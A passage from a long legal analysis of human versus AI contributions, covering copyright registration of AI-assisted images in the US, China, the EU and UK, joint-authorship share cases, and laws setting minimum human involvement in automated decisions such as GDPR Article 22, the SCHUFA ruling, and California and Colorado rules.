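A refusal to register doesn't remove any copyright that Allen already has in his edits, because copyright begins when someone creates an original work. Registration makes a copyright easier to enforce. Courts presume that a registered copyright is valid and that the facts in the certificate are correct. The Office says the public can rely on that presumption only if applicants disclose what they didn't make.

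The test depends on applicants being honest about their use of AI. Neither Kashtanova nor Allen mentioned Midjourney when they first applied. An applicant who hides her use of AI may get a broader registration than she deserves, although a court can invalidate it if she knowingly failed to disclaim material that she should have disclaimed.

### A yes or no for each part

In the same brief, the Office calls its inquiry into authorship "not a binary inquiry". That is true of a whole work, which can contain a lot of human expression or very little, but less true of its parts. For each part, a person either supplied original expression or didn't.

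Suppose that a grants officer at a private foundation publishes a guide for applicants. (Her employer would probably own the copyright, but the test for human authorship is the same.)

| Part of the guide | How she made it | Copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | She wrote it | Yes |
| Advice on budgets | The AI wrote it from a one-line prompt | No |
| Advice on timetables | She rewrote much of the AI's draft | Yes, in her changes |
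| Twelve sample answers | She chose them from 50 that the AI wrote, and put them in order | Yes, in a creative selection and order, but not in the answers |
| Cover picture | The AI made it from a long prompt | No |

Another foundation could copy the advice on budgets but not the introduction. The officer doesn't have to show that she contributed more than the AI or that she made a certain percentage of the guide. If she had written only the introduction, she would still have copyright in it.

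This approach is older than generative AI. In *Urantia Foundation v. Maaherra* (1997), a federal appeals court held that copyright covered the way people had compiled a book of messages supposedly from spiritual beings, but not the messages themselves.

The measure of contribution closest to the copyright test is control over features. But the Copyright Office doesn't weight the parts of a work or add them up, so it avoids arguments about how much an introduction should count relative to a cover.

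Allen would get more credit under the other measures. Under the but-for test, every part of his picture depended on him, since Midjourney wouldn't have produced any of it without his prompts. Under a measure based on information, he would get credit for every prompt that made the final image more predictable. The Office counts neither kind of contribution, because he could have affected the whole picture without choosing how any particular part of it looked.

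The test also partly resembles the threshold-then-share view. It sets a low minimum of creativity for each part of a work, and the extent of a person's copyright then depends on how many parts meet it. But no second author holds the remaining share, so the AI-made parts have no author.

Whether a user counts as an author can depend on how we divide the work into elements. Keirsey arranged about 35 elements, unless we count his whole picture as one, in which case he merely chose an output he liked. Allen's picture also contains many figures, fabrics and lights, but the AI generated them together. The Office seems to count things as separate elements when the user could keep, change or move them separately. That is a reasonable way to identify control, but it makes a person's authorship depend partly on her software's editing tools.

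Battat (2026) proposes that courts treat the degree of human contribution as a factual matter and leave judges to decide, yes or no, whether it amounts to authorship in law. A judge would still have to decide how much control over one element of a work is enough.

### Cameras, chance and Edward Lee's argument

Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* reports that Allen has compared his use of Midjourney to using a camera. The comparison has some merit, because a photographer in a forest can have copyright in her photograph even though she didn't design the leaves and her camera recorded thousands of details she never noticed. Allen says his prompts described the subject, tone, composition and use of colour, which sounds like at least as much creative work as pressing a shutter button.

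Other artists rely on chance. Jackson Pollock couldn't fully control where his paint landed, and a wildlife photographer may leave a camera in place until an animal happens to walk past.

The Office replies that chance doesn't disqualify a work. Pollock chose the colours, the number of layers and where to add paint, and carried out these choices with his own body. The wildlife photographer chose the angle, location and exposure. Photographers also don't get copyright in everything their cameras record, as *Harney* shows. In Allen's case, the Office treats randomness as evidence of how much of the image he left to Midjourney.

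That is a good answer to Allen's claim to the whole picture, but it doesn't fully explain why his prompts should count for nothing towards authorship. A photographer's choice to light a singer from behind counts, yet the Office would call the same lighting an idea if Allen asked for it in a prompt. The difference is supposed to be that the photographer fixes one particular pattern of light, whereas many different pictures could match the prompt. But a prompt that gave the position of every figure and lamp would leave far fewer possibilities than one that just asked for an opera in space.

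The law professors Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag told the Copyright Office that a sufficiently detailed prompt should make the user an author. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI Generated Works* points out that the Office didn't fully explain why very detailed prompts, combined with extensive refinement, would not be enough for authorship.

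This is partly because Midjourney, the software Allen used, didn't handle detailed prompts very well. Its guide recommended short, simple sentences and warned that a request for a party with "no cake" would probably produce a cake. In another example from the court record, a prompt for a happy white bunny with low ears produced four bunnies, several with high ears and one missing an ear. Allen's prompts may have worked better, but he kept them secret, so the Office couldn't compare them with his picture.

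Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to Munck Wilson Mandala's *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*. Lee argues that a person is an author if she contributes at least minimal creativity to the origin of a work. Selecting or arranging elements can be enough, so many works made with prompts would qualify, but works that a machine generated entirely on its own would not. If he is right, the Office demands much more than the slight creativity *Feist* requires.

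The Office answers that it refused registration because much of the picture's expression wasn't Allen's, not because it found the picture uncreative. A low standard for creativity doesn't make someone the author of expression that came from elsewhere. This distinction is sound, but it doesn't defeat Lee's argument, which is also about where the work came from. Gervais's gallery visitor would fail Lee's test because the painting existed before she arrived, whereas Allen's picture didn't exist before he wrote his prompts.

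A harder problem for Lee is how much of the work the user's copyright would cover. *Feist* limits authors to what they originated. If Allen's prompts made him an author, a court would still have to decide whether his copyright covered details he had never thought about, such as a fold in a dress. The court would need to separate his contribution from Midjourney's, much as the Office already tries to do.

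Some critics doubt that anyone can reliably separate the human and AI contributions to a work. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) describes a brief in *Thaler* that called the Office's guidelines unworkable and cited its refusal to register Allen's picture. The guidelines do seem workable for routine applications. By January 2025 the Office had registered hundreds of works containing AI-generated material, and a year later it put the number of registrations for works created using AI in the thousands. But a book that disclaims its AI-made pictures is easy to register, and those numbers don't show that the Office could separate the human and AI contributions to one heavily edited picture.

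### The case in Colorado

No ruling in Allen's case had appeared by early December 2026. When one comes, it may not settle how much control a prompt can give. The judge mainly has to decide whether the Office's refusal was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful, based on the information it had at the time. The government says that even if Allen wins, the court can only send his application back for reconsideration. But the judge interprets the Copyright Act independently, so he could still reject the Office's view of what makes someone an author.

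Allen's software also dates from 2022. The U.S. Copyright Office says the case doesn't concern newer systems, available since early 2025, that let people edit an image step by step in plain English. A user can now ask such a system to keep the cat and remove the human hand. She still only writes prompts, but she works more like Keirsey than like Allen. The Office's 2025 report said that better control over expression might change its conclusion about prompts. It also warned that users could have less control if systems did more automatic rewriting of their prompts.

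## Joint authorship shares and AI rulings in other countries

When two people have written something together, English courts sometimes calculate each person's share of the work. They decide whether each did enough to be an author, and then how much of the copyright each should own. The US Copyright Office never calculates shares. American courts require much more of a joint author than English courts do, and they don't divide a work according to who did what.

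### The adviser on *Malcolm X*

Jefri Aalmuhammed had made a documentary about Malcolm X and knew a great deal about Islam. Denzel Washington asked him to help him prepare to star in Spike Lee's 1992 film *Malcolm X*. Aalmuhammed gave evidence that he rewrote dialogue, created at least two scenes, directed actors on set and edited parts of the film. The credits listed him as an "Islamic Technical Consultant", and he sued to be recognised as a co-author of the whole film.

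In *Aalmuhammed v. Lee* (2000), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected Aalmuhammed's claim to be a co-author. The judges accepted that he might have had copyright in the passages he wrote if they had stood alone. But they held that an author of a joint work usually has control over all of it, and Lee had been free to reject anything Aalmuhammed suggested. Nobody had given any outward sign of intending him to be a co-author either. The court let him pursue a separate claim for payment.

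The judges worried that a lower threshold would make far too many people joint authors. They thought the person who controlled the colour of the lighting had contributed a striking amount to *Malcolm X*, but that no one would call that person its author. They also thought directors would stop consulting experts if an expert could end up owning part of the film.

That second worry arises because joint authors own equal shares under US law unless they agree otherwise, however much each contributed. An adviser who barely qualified as a joint author could therefore own as much as the director.

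### Julia Kogan's 20 percent

Nicholas Martin, a television writer, received the only writing credit for *Florence Foster Jenkins*, a 2016 film about an heiress who sang opera badly. Julia Kogan, an opera singer, was in a relationship with him for much of the time he was working on it, and they often discussed the characters, plot and music. In 2017 a judge rejected her claim to be a joint author, but in *Martin v Kogan* (2019) the Court of Appeal set that decision aside and ordered a new trial.

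Under the Court of Appeal's test, joint authors must work together on a shared plan, and their contributions must not be distinct from each other. Each must also contribute something that expresses their "own intellectual creation", which means making free and expressive choices. This threshold is low, and the 1709 Blog (2019) points out that eleven words can meet it, whereas English courts once ruled that an attractive 16-bar saxophone solo was not enough.

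Joint authorship doesn't depend only on how much someone contributes. Ezra Pound proposed huge cuts and revisions to T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the Court of Appeal said he wasn't a joint author because he was acting as a friend and critic. In an earlier case, a session musician became a joint author by adding a four-bar riff to a pop song that was largely complete before anyone hired him.

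The Court of Appeal also held that someone can be a joint author even if a colleague has the final say. Joint authors do not have to accept responsibility for the work's contents, although accepting it is one of the four conditions that medical journals set for authors.

In the High Court's *Nicholas Martin v Julia Kogan* (2021), Mr Justice Meade found that Kogan was a joint author and then considered how much she had contributed. Wolters Kluwer's *Martin v Kogan 2* explains how he divided the work into two stages:

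| Stage | Part of the whole work | Kogan's part of that stage | Kogan's part of the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing the story, up to the final outline | 1/3 | 1/3 | 11.1% |
| Writing the screenplay | 2/3 | 1/10 | 6.7% |
| Total | | | 17.8% |

Meade gave her 20 percent, so he seems to have rounded up. He called the assessment "highly subjective". If he had weighted the two stages equally, the same method would have given her 21.7 percent.

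Kogan's 20 percent share of the copyright reflects both how many creative contributions she made and how much they mattered. It doesn't measure counterfactual dependence. She had the original idea for a film about Jenkins, so there might have been no screenplay without her, but Meade gave that little weight. His method is closer to listing and weighting features, and it has the same weakness, since the answer depends on how someone divides up the work.

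A court must still put a number on each author's share if there is money to divide. Mishcon de Reya's *Claim of joint authorship in Florence Foster Jenkins screenplay succeeds* (2021) reports that the film companies could keep distributing the film if they paid Kogan 20 percent of any future fees due to Martin. English judges presume equal shares but may depart from them when the evidence justifies it.

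Meade also gave little weight to Martin's final say over Kogan's suggestions, because the only creative decision it involved was whether to include each one. By that reasoning, the grants officer's two criteria would count for more than her final check of the AI's recommendations. The reasoning makes sense for a screenplay, whose value lies in its characters and dialogue, but less so for a grant decision, whose whole purpose is to accept or reject.

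### A portrait made with Stable Diffusion

Courts in China have had to apply similar ideas to people who work with AI. In February 2023, someone the court calls Li used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman at dusk, and posted it online. Liu, a blogger, used the picture to illustrate a poem. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), the Beijing Internet Court held that Li was the picture's author and owned the copyright.

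Li showed the court how to make the picture again:

1. Li downloaded two models that other people had made, one of them an add-on for a particular style of portrait.
2. Li typed a list of prompts describing the woman, her pose, the light and the look of the film, and a longer list of things to leave out. Li had copied most of the second list from an online forum.
3. Li chose settings such as the picture's height and the seed, and generated a first image.
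4. Li changed the weight of the add-on model, then changed the seed by one, then added prompts such as "shy" and "cool pose". The image after this last change was the one Li posted.

The judges accepted that the software had "drawn" nearly all of the lines and colours. But they found that Li had used prompts to design the woman and settings to design the layout, and that the later changes reflected Li's taste and judgment. When Li changed a prompt or a setting in court, the picture changed, so the judges concluded that the process wasn't mechanical and that other people would have produced different pictures.

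That last argument shows only that Li influenced the picture, not that Li controlled it. Lowering the seed by one changes the picture, but Li could not predict how. Asking for a woman who looks at the camera is better evidence of control, because Li could expect to get one.

Like the US Copyright Office, the judges compared prompting with hiring an artist, but they drew the opposite conclusion. They agreed that the painter, not the client, is normally the creator of a commissioned painting, and explained that painters have a will of their own and make their own choices. But they thought that an AI model has no free will and that its designers had only made a tool, so Li was the only possible creator.

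But a person can have no rival and still not be an author, like someone who picks up a beautiful pebble on a beach. The ruling therefore depends on the finding that Li's prompts and settings expressed enough of Li's own choices. Li, who generated four images, made far fewer choices than Jason Allen, who used at least 624 prompts.

### Proving what the person did

In March 2025, a court in Changshu upheld copyright protection for a second AI-made picture. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the picture as half a heart floating on water, with its reflection completing the shape. Its creator, Lin, generated it with Midjourney and refined it in Photoshop.

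That same month, a court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect three pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs. The woman who made them had posted the pictures with her prompts, hoping to interest furniture makers. After talks with her failed, the defendants used her prompts to generate similar designs, modified them, and sold chairs based on them. The court held that her contribution was too small. She had made the pictures in a single pass and couldn't produce them again from nearly identical prompts, according to *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The court said that users must document how they made a picture and show that they made distinctive choices and changes.

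The lawyers' commentary argues that all three courts applied one principle to different facts, since Li and Lin had kept adjusting their pictures and the chair designer hadn't. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Intellectual Property 2026*, describe the more recent rulings as a stricter approach. Both descriptions are partly right. The number of adjustments separates the cases, but the demand for a repeatable result is new and questionable. Whether someone can generate the same picture twice depends largely on the software and on whether she kept the seed. A photographer can't photograph the same flash of lightning twice, but she is still the author of her photograph.

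The Beijing Internet Court has also turned down a claim for lack of evidence. China IP Law Update's *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* reports the case of Zhou, who claimed to have made a picture of a crystal cat pendant. Zhou had no record of the original process and tried to recreate it during the lawsuit, using a software function that writes a description of a finished image. The result did not show what Zhou had originally typed. Li had also recreated a picture for the court, but with the original prompts and settings. A higher court upheld the decision against Zhou.

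Wang Yanjie, a judge who commented on the case, said that making a picture with AI takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts must check each time whether the user did anything original. She advised people to keep their prompts, sketches, and records of what they selected and changed. Relying on such evidence does not change the minimum contribution in principle, but makes it harder to meet in practice, because someone who made plenty of creative choices could still lose if she deleted her records. The grants officer would be in the same position if she had carefully read the 94 files on which she agreed with the AI but written nothing down.

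Claims are easier to prove when people write something substantial first. In a case about short dramas made with AI, a court in Guangzhou convicted two people of copying and reselling more than 1,700 works. Mondaq's *China court decision on AI copyright creation and copying* reports that the court found the dramas original because their creators had supplied scripts, plot outlines and detailed prompts. A court in Wuhan has since ruled against a company that copied an entire 47-episode drama, changed its title and added advertisements, according to 经视直播's *湖北首例AI短剧著作权侵权案宣判* (2026).

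Prompts themselves can also be copied. China IP Law Update's *Shanghai Huangpu District People’s Court* (2026) describes a Shanghai case in which a company argued that its six sets of Midjourney prompts were literary works comparable to screenplays. The court disagreed in November 2025, although McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI prompts* notes that it left room for more elaborate prompts to qualify. The ruling is compatible with *Li v. Liu*, because a plain list of words can be unoriginal as a text and still record real choices about a picture. But Li's prompts were also a list, and it is a little strange that someone can own a picture because of prompts that anyone may copy.

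These decisions came from lower courts, whose rulings may now become more uniform. In September 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued its first guidelines on AI disputes, which cover copyright among other subjects, according to ChinaTechNews' *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Guidelines* (2026).

### Free and creative choices in Europe

English judges took the phrase "own intellectual creation" from the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on originality bind courts in all the member states. In *Painer*, a case about portrait photographs, the Court held that a work is original if its author made free and creative choices that give it a personal touch. A photographer can make such choices before taking a portrait (background, pose and lighting), while taking it (framing and angle) and afterwards (how to develop the picture).

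In *Funke Medien*, which concerned German military status reports, the Court said that the work and skill of preparing them were irrelevant and that the writers had to have expressed creativity in choosing and arranging the words. In *Mio* and *konektra*, two furniture cases decided together in December 2025, the Court added that even a free choice isn't enough if it leaves no mark of the author's personality on the object. A designer's intentions can be relevant but aren't decisive.

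Someone who writes prompts can make free choices, including many of those listed in *Painer*. Li chose the pose, the light and the photographic style. It is less clear whether those choices are still recognisable in a picture whose details came from the software.

Elmahjub (2025), in *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, argues that unedited AI output should belong to everyone, because generative AI severs the link between what a person intends and what the work expresses. He compares a prompt to the starting point of a random process. "Severs" seems too strong, since a user who asks for a picture of a woman looking at the camera, and gets one, has intended and caused that feature of it. But many other features may owe nothing to the user, and Elmahjub is right that the user could not have predicted them.

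National courts have had few chances to apply the European test to an AI image whose creation was well documented. In 2023 a court in Prague dismissed a claim over an image made with DALL-E because the claimant hadn't proved that he created it. The court also suggested that a prompt might be only an idea.

### Authors without creative input in the United Kingdom

British law has a special rule for *computer-generated works*, which it defines as works with no human author. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of such a work is whoever made "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work". The copyright lasts 50 years instead of the author's lifetime plus 70.

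This rule doesn't require the person to have made a creative choice. It can also be unclear who made the arrangements. In *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), the High Court decided that the images in a pool video game were authored by the programmer, not by the player whose shots determined which images appeared. Someone who types a prompt does more to shape the result than that player did, but a developer could still argue that building the image generator was the necessary arrangement.

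The rule also fits badly with the requirement that works be original. If originality means expressing an author's own intellectual creation, a work with no human author can't be original, and the rule is unnecessary for original works because they already have a human author. Elmahjub reports that the UK Intellectual Property Office questioned in a 2024 consultation whether the rule suits generative AI, but left it unchanged pending further review.

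### One picture under each test

Suppose a woman wants a picture of a lighthouse in a storm. She enters 200 prompts, adjusts the seed and the shape of the image, and picks one result. She doesn't edit it, but she keeps a full record of the process.

| Test | Is she the author? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US Copyright Office | No | Prompting and choosing don't give her enough control over the expression |
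| *Li v. Liu* | Probably | Her prompts, settings and adjustments express her choices |
| Later Chinese rulings | Probably, but not if she had lost her records | She has to prove what she chose and changed |
| European Union | Unclear | Her choices were free, but they must also show in the picture |
| UK rule for computer-generated works | Probably | She arranged for the picture to exist, and creativity isn't required |

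The disagreement is partly about how much detail a person's choices must determine. The US Copyright Office would treat "a lighthouse in a storm, lit from the left" as an idea, while the Beijing judges treated similar requests as part of designing the picture. The tests also differ in what the user would own. In Beijing, Li got copyright in the whole image, including details that no prompt mentioned.

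If she had sent the same 200 requests to a human illustrator, she might be a joint author in England. The Court of Appeal approved the earlier decision in *Cala Homes*, where a director who gave an architect detailed instructions for a house became a joint owner of the copyright in the drawings, although the architect drew them. In the United States, her control over the picture would help her claim, but the Ninth Circuit also requires each joint author to contribute something copyrightable, and a client's instructions usually count as ideas, which copyright does not protect.

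An English judge could therefore give her a modest share of the copyright if she had worked with a human illustrator. If she used an AI system, there is nobody else to hold the rest, so a judge who finds that she did just enough to count as an author may have to give her the copyright in the entire picture.

### Is the minimum discovered or chosen?

Courts can disagree even when there is a right answer, just as doctors can disagree about a diagnosis when one of them is wrong. Doctors can usually run another test, but the Copyright Office and the Beijing judges could agree on every word the woman typed and everything the software did, and still disagree about whether she was the author.

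The reasons judges give also suggest that they are choosing where to draw the line. The Ninth Circuit wanted directors to feel free to ask for advice, and the Beijing judges wanted to encourage people to create things with new tools. These are reasons to put the line somewhere useful, and they would be irrelevant if the judges were only reporting where it already was. The English Court of Appeal was more reluctant to rely on policy. It followed an earlier decision that joint authors needn't have intended to share authorship, because the statute doesn't mention such a requirement, though Parliament had itself chosen the statute's wording.

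Some of the law looks less like a choice each country has made, because courts in all of them look for a person whose own decisions shaped the work. None would treat a technician who restarts the server as the author. The UK rule isn't really an exception, because it applies only when there is no human author, and then treats someone as the author so that the work has an owner. Countries seem to agree widely on the kind of contribution that makes someone an author, but much less on how much of it a person needs.

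How much contribution it is reasonable to require for joint authorship depends partly on what a joint author receives. The Ninth Circuit's high threshold makes sense if every joint author gets an equal share, and the English threshold can be low because Kogan could receive only 20 percent. Anyone who proposes a minimum human contribution to decisions made with AI would likewise have to say what an official gains, or becomes responsible for, by meeting it.

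## Legal minimums for human involvement in decisions

Someone denied a loan or a scholarship is more likely to rely on data protection or consumer law than on copyright law, which settles who owns a text or a picture. Some data protection and consumer laws give people extra rights when a machine contributed too much to a decision about them or a person contributed too little. These laws protect individuals and mostly cover areas such as credit, jobs, housing and education. Suppose, then, that the grants officer's 100 applicants are students seeking help with tuition fees, and that each law covers her office.

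### "Solely" automated decisions in the European Union

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (GDPR.eu, *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*). The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

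Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under joint guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities finalised in 2018, an office cannot avoid the article by paying someone to click "approve". Human oversight must be more than a token gesture, so the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, explains automated processing as processing "without human intervention", which, read literally, would let token approval take a decision outside Article 22.

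The EU's highest court went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to someone the court calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information. OQ asked SCHUFA about the data behind that information, but SCHUFA withheld the details of its scoring as a trade secret. It also argued that Article 22 didn't apply to scoring, because the lender made the decision.

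In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract, the National Law Review reports. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the judges relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior, in which an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The judges also worried about a gap in protection, since a lender can't explain a score that it didn't calculate, and SCHUFA, the company that calculated the score, could have refused to explain a decision that it said it didn't make. They sent the case back to Germany, where a court in Wiesbaden had to decide whether a national exemption allows this kind of scoring, Michalsons notes.

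Under the ruling, a bank employee's signature doesn't exempt a decision from Article 22, even if she had full authority to approve the loan regardless of the score. But a high refusal rate is only indirect evidence that lenders rely on the score, because careful lenders might reject the same people based on their own evidence.

The grants officer rejected 47 of the 50 applications (94 percent) that the AI recommended rejecting. If an outside company ran the AI, someone could argue that the AI's recommendations were already decisions. If her own office ran it, the dispute would be about whether her review was more than a token gesture.

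### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 in that version, and the change has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".

The Act doesn't define "meaningful". It requires anyone applying the test to consider how far the decision came from profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. It also lets the government make regulations listing cases that do or don't count as meaningful involvement.

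Failing the test has milder consequences than it used to. An organisation can now make most significant decisions automatically if it tells the people affected and lets them comment, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Tighter restrictions apply when the decision uses sensitive data, such as health records. So the minimum mostly determines which safeguards an applicant gets, and only sometimes whether the decision was lawful.

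The minimum is much lower for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human "an opportunity" to accept, reject or influence them. An officer's power to reject a decision therefore meets the minimum, even if the officer never opens the file.

### Replacing a human in California

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on 1 January 2027. They apply to technology that processes personal information to "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking". As Faegre Drinker (2025) explains, a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the technology's output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must do or have three things:

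1. know how to interpret and use the output
2. review and analyse the output and any other relevant information
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

The law firm Wyrick Robbins asks how "substantially replace" differs from "replace", since both seem to mean that no human was involved. The three requirements suggest that a system replaces a human when nobody takes part in the decision, and substantially replaces one when somebody takes part but doesn't meet the requirements.

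Before settling on the final rules, the California Privacy Protection Agency considered a draft that covered technology used to "substantially facilitate" human decisions, which the National Law Review describes as being a "key factor" in them. That draft could have covered an officer who studied every file but gave the AI's score a lot of weight. The final rules don't cover her decision because she reviews each file carefully, however much the score influences her.

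### Colorado's limit on the machine

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in important decisions, but it never took effect. On 14 May 2026 the governor signed a replacement that applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). A legal challenge by the AI company xAI was pending when he signed it.

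The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies when an automated system "materially influences" a decision. The system's output must affect the outcome and be a "non-de minimis factor", one that isn't too small to matter. The Act's examples include scoring and recommending. It excludes incidental, trivial or clerical uses.

Lawyers disagree about whether this is a lower bar than "substantial factor". Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) suggests that it is, because a factor can be more than trivial without being substantial. ZwillGen thinks the new test is somewhat narrower. Mondaq, discussing a proposal with the same key wording, explains that the old definition only required a system to assist with a decision and be *capable* of altering it, whereas now the output has to affect the outcome. Mondaq's reading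 is more persuasive because the old law had its own definition of "substantial factor", while Goodwin's follows the ordinary meaning of the words.

The state attorney general has to fill in the details by 1 January 2027. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two ways to define a de minimis factor:

- Standard 1 covers only a factor with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" effect. Other factors may have mattered more, but that alone doesn't make the AI's output de minimis.
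- Standard 2 covers any factor that isn't substantial. The output may be de minimis if independent factors played a "significantly larger role".

Standard 1 limits the AI's role in absolute terms, while Standard 2 limits it mostly in relative terms. If the officer reads every file closely but also gives the AI's score some weight, the Act would cover her decisions under Standard 1. It might not cover them under Standard 2 if the files mattered much more to her than the score did.

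An interim draft in October adopted Standard 2, according to *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), which sets out the views of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. The phrase "significantly larger role" brings back the difficulty of comparing causes that have no common unit. The August version of Standard 2 partly avoids this by listing things to check, most of which concern the person, including whether she reviewed independent information, understood the subject and could have changed the decision. These checks turn a limit on the machine's role into something close to California's minimum for human involvement.

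### Agreement as evidence against the reviewer

Under both Colorado standards, the law also presumes that a system's recommendation about someone materially influenced the decision if the decision-maker saw it and the outcome matched it. This presumption would apply against the grants officer's office in 94 of her 100 cases.

Crenshaw objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It also applies to a trained reviewer who reaches the same conclusion as the AI on independent grounds, so it seems to punish the use of accurate systems and discourages offices from paying for human review. The Chamber wants the presumption to depend instead on the reviewer's authority, understanding and independence.

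The criticism is right that agreement alone doesn't prove influence. But a presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence, and the office knows far more than a rejected student about how its staff work. The office can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial other information. Standard 1 in the August notice also listed a judgment the officer recorded *before* seeing the AI's output, which would be especially good evidence. An office that collected such records would have little trouble rebutting the presumption when its officers agreed with a good system.

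The presumption would be unfair to a careful officer whose employer kept no records, but its limited consequences make it easier to accept. The office has to give notice that it uses the system and, after an unfavourable decision, explain the system's role and offer ways to correct data and get a human review. It doesn't have to reverse the decision or admit wrongdoing.

The Act does set minimum requirements for the human who conducts that later review. The reviewer must have authority to approve, change or override the decision. She must be trained, consider the available primary evidence, and have enough information to understand the output's purpose, its limitations and the main factors behind it. She must also "not default to the system output". But an office has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Ogletree Deakins reports that the August draft rules would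 reinforce the reviewer's independence, and Crenshaw complains that the October draft still requires more than the Act does.

### The grants officer under each test

A legal minimum for human involvement and a legal maximum for AI influence can give different results, because human and AI contributions don't have to add up to a fixed total. An officer who studies a file thoroughly may also be swayed by the AI's score. She would then meet California's minimum, but the AI's influence could still exceed Colorado's maximum.

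| Test | What it sets | Her six reversals | The other 94 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with the 2018 guidelines | Minimum for the human | Probably enough | Enough only if she considered the relevant data |
| SCHUFA ruling | Maximum for the machine | AI probably below it | AI above it if she drew strongly on its recommendations |
| UK Act | Minimum for the human | Probably enough | Depends on how she reviewed them |
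| UK intelligence services | Minimum for the human | Enough | Enough, since she could have refused |
| California | Minimum for the human | Probably enough | Enough only if she understood the output and reviewed the files |
| Colorado | Maximum for the machine | No presumption | Presumed above it, unless the office shows otherwise |

"Probably" is necessary even for the reversals, because she might have made them at random.

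The record of 100 decisions leaves out three facts needed for most of these tests. The first is how much authority she had to overrule the system. Her six reversals stood, so she evidently had some, but a director might have stopped a seventh. A job description wouldn't settle this, as Michael McDonald's experience at NEH shows. An auditor would have to find out what happened when officers disagreed with the system more often than their managers liked.

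How well she understands the AI is also unknown. She may have years of experience with student finance and still not know why the AI gave an application 3 for its budget instead of 4, or that it misreads budgets in foreign currencies. California requires her to know how to use the output, which is less demanding than knowing how the software works. Colorado's review standard includes the output's limitations, so not knowing about the currency problem would matter there.

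The time she spent on each case is the easiest of the three to measure. None of these tests specifies a number of minutes, and a long time doesn't prove that she was thinking. A short time can still rule out a proper review. If she finished all 100 in an hour, she averaged 36 seconds on each, which isn't enough to read a ten-page application and check its budget. The office would also need times for individual files, because an average can hide large differences between them.

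Writing two of the criteria does surprisingly little to establish her involvement under these laws. The UK test concerns involvement in "the taking of the decision", and California's concerns review of the output, which both suggest that a person must work on the individual case. If she had written all five criteria and left the AI to apply them, the results might have followed her reasons closely, but every decision would probably still count as automated. Colorado comes closest to giving credit for setting a standard. Crenshaw reports that its October draft accepts a consistently applied cut-off, such as a minimum exam grade, as evidence that the AI did not influence the decision.

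The difference fits the purpose of these laws, since an applicant with unusual circumstances needs someone who can notice them. A person who wrote good criteria last year can't do that, even if she has a strong claim to be the author of the policy.

### Review in practice

Human review often falls short of these standards. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed this account of its process. If the figure is right, the doctors had authority and medical training but can't have analysed anything, so they would fail the second of California's three requirements.

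The DOGE staff who ended the NEH grants would also do badly under California's rules, although those rules wouldn't cover a federal agency. Fox and Cavanaugh had effective control over the outcome, but neither opened the applications. Fox was also unsure what "DEI" meant in ChatGPT's answers, which makes it doubtful that he knew how to interpret them.

Neither example gives a failure rate, and both became public because something had gone wrong. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies alongside research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that people are generally unable to do the checking that such policies expect of them. Douer and Meyer's weaker students, who did worse with an accurate aid than the aid did alone, show that a reviewer can be independent without being good at catching mistakes.

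Overall rates of refusal or agreement don't show how carefully people reviewed the decisions either. The lenders in the SCHUFA case could have refused applicants after careful review or none, and the officer could have agreed with the AI in the same way.

A legal minimum may also change what offices record more than what reviewers do. An office can ask an officer to tick a box on a form confirming that she considered all the relevant evidence, but she can tick it in a second whether or not she did. Testing officers with altered applications would be a better way to check whether they consider the evidence.

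### Copyright as a model for decisions

Copyright law has worked out in some detail how to separate human and AI contributions. Laws on decisions made with AI raise similar problems of evidence, but they value different contributions, so copyright's test may not suit them.

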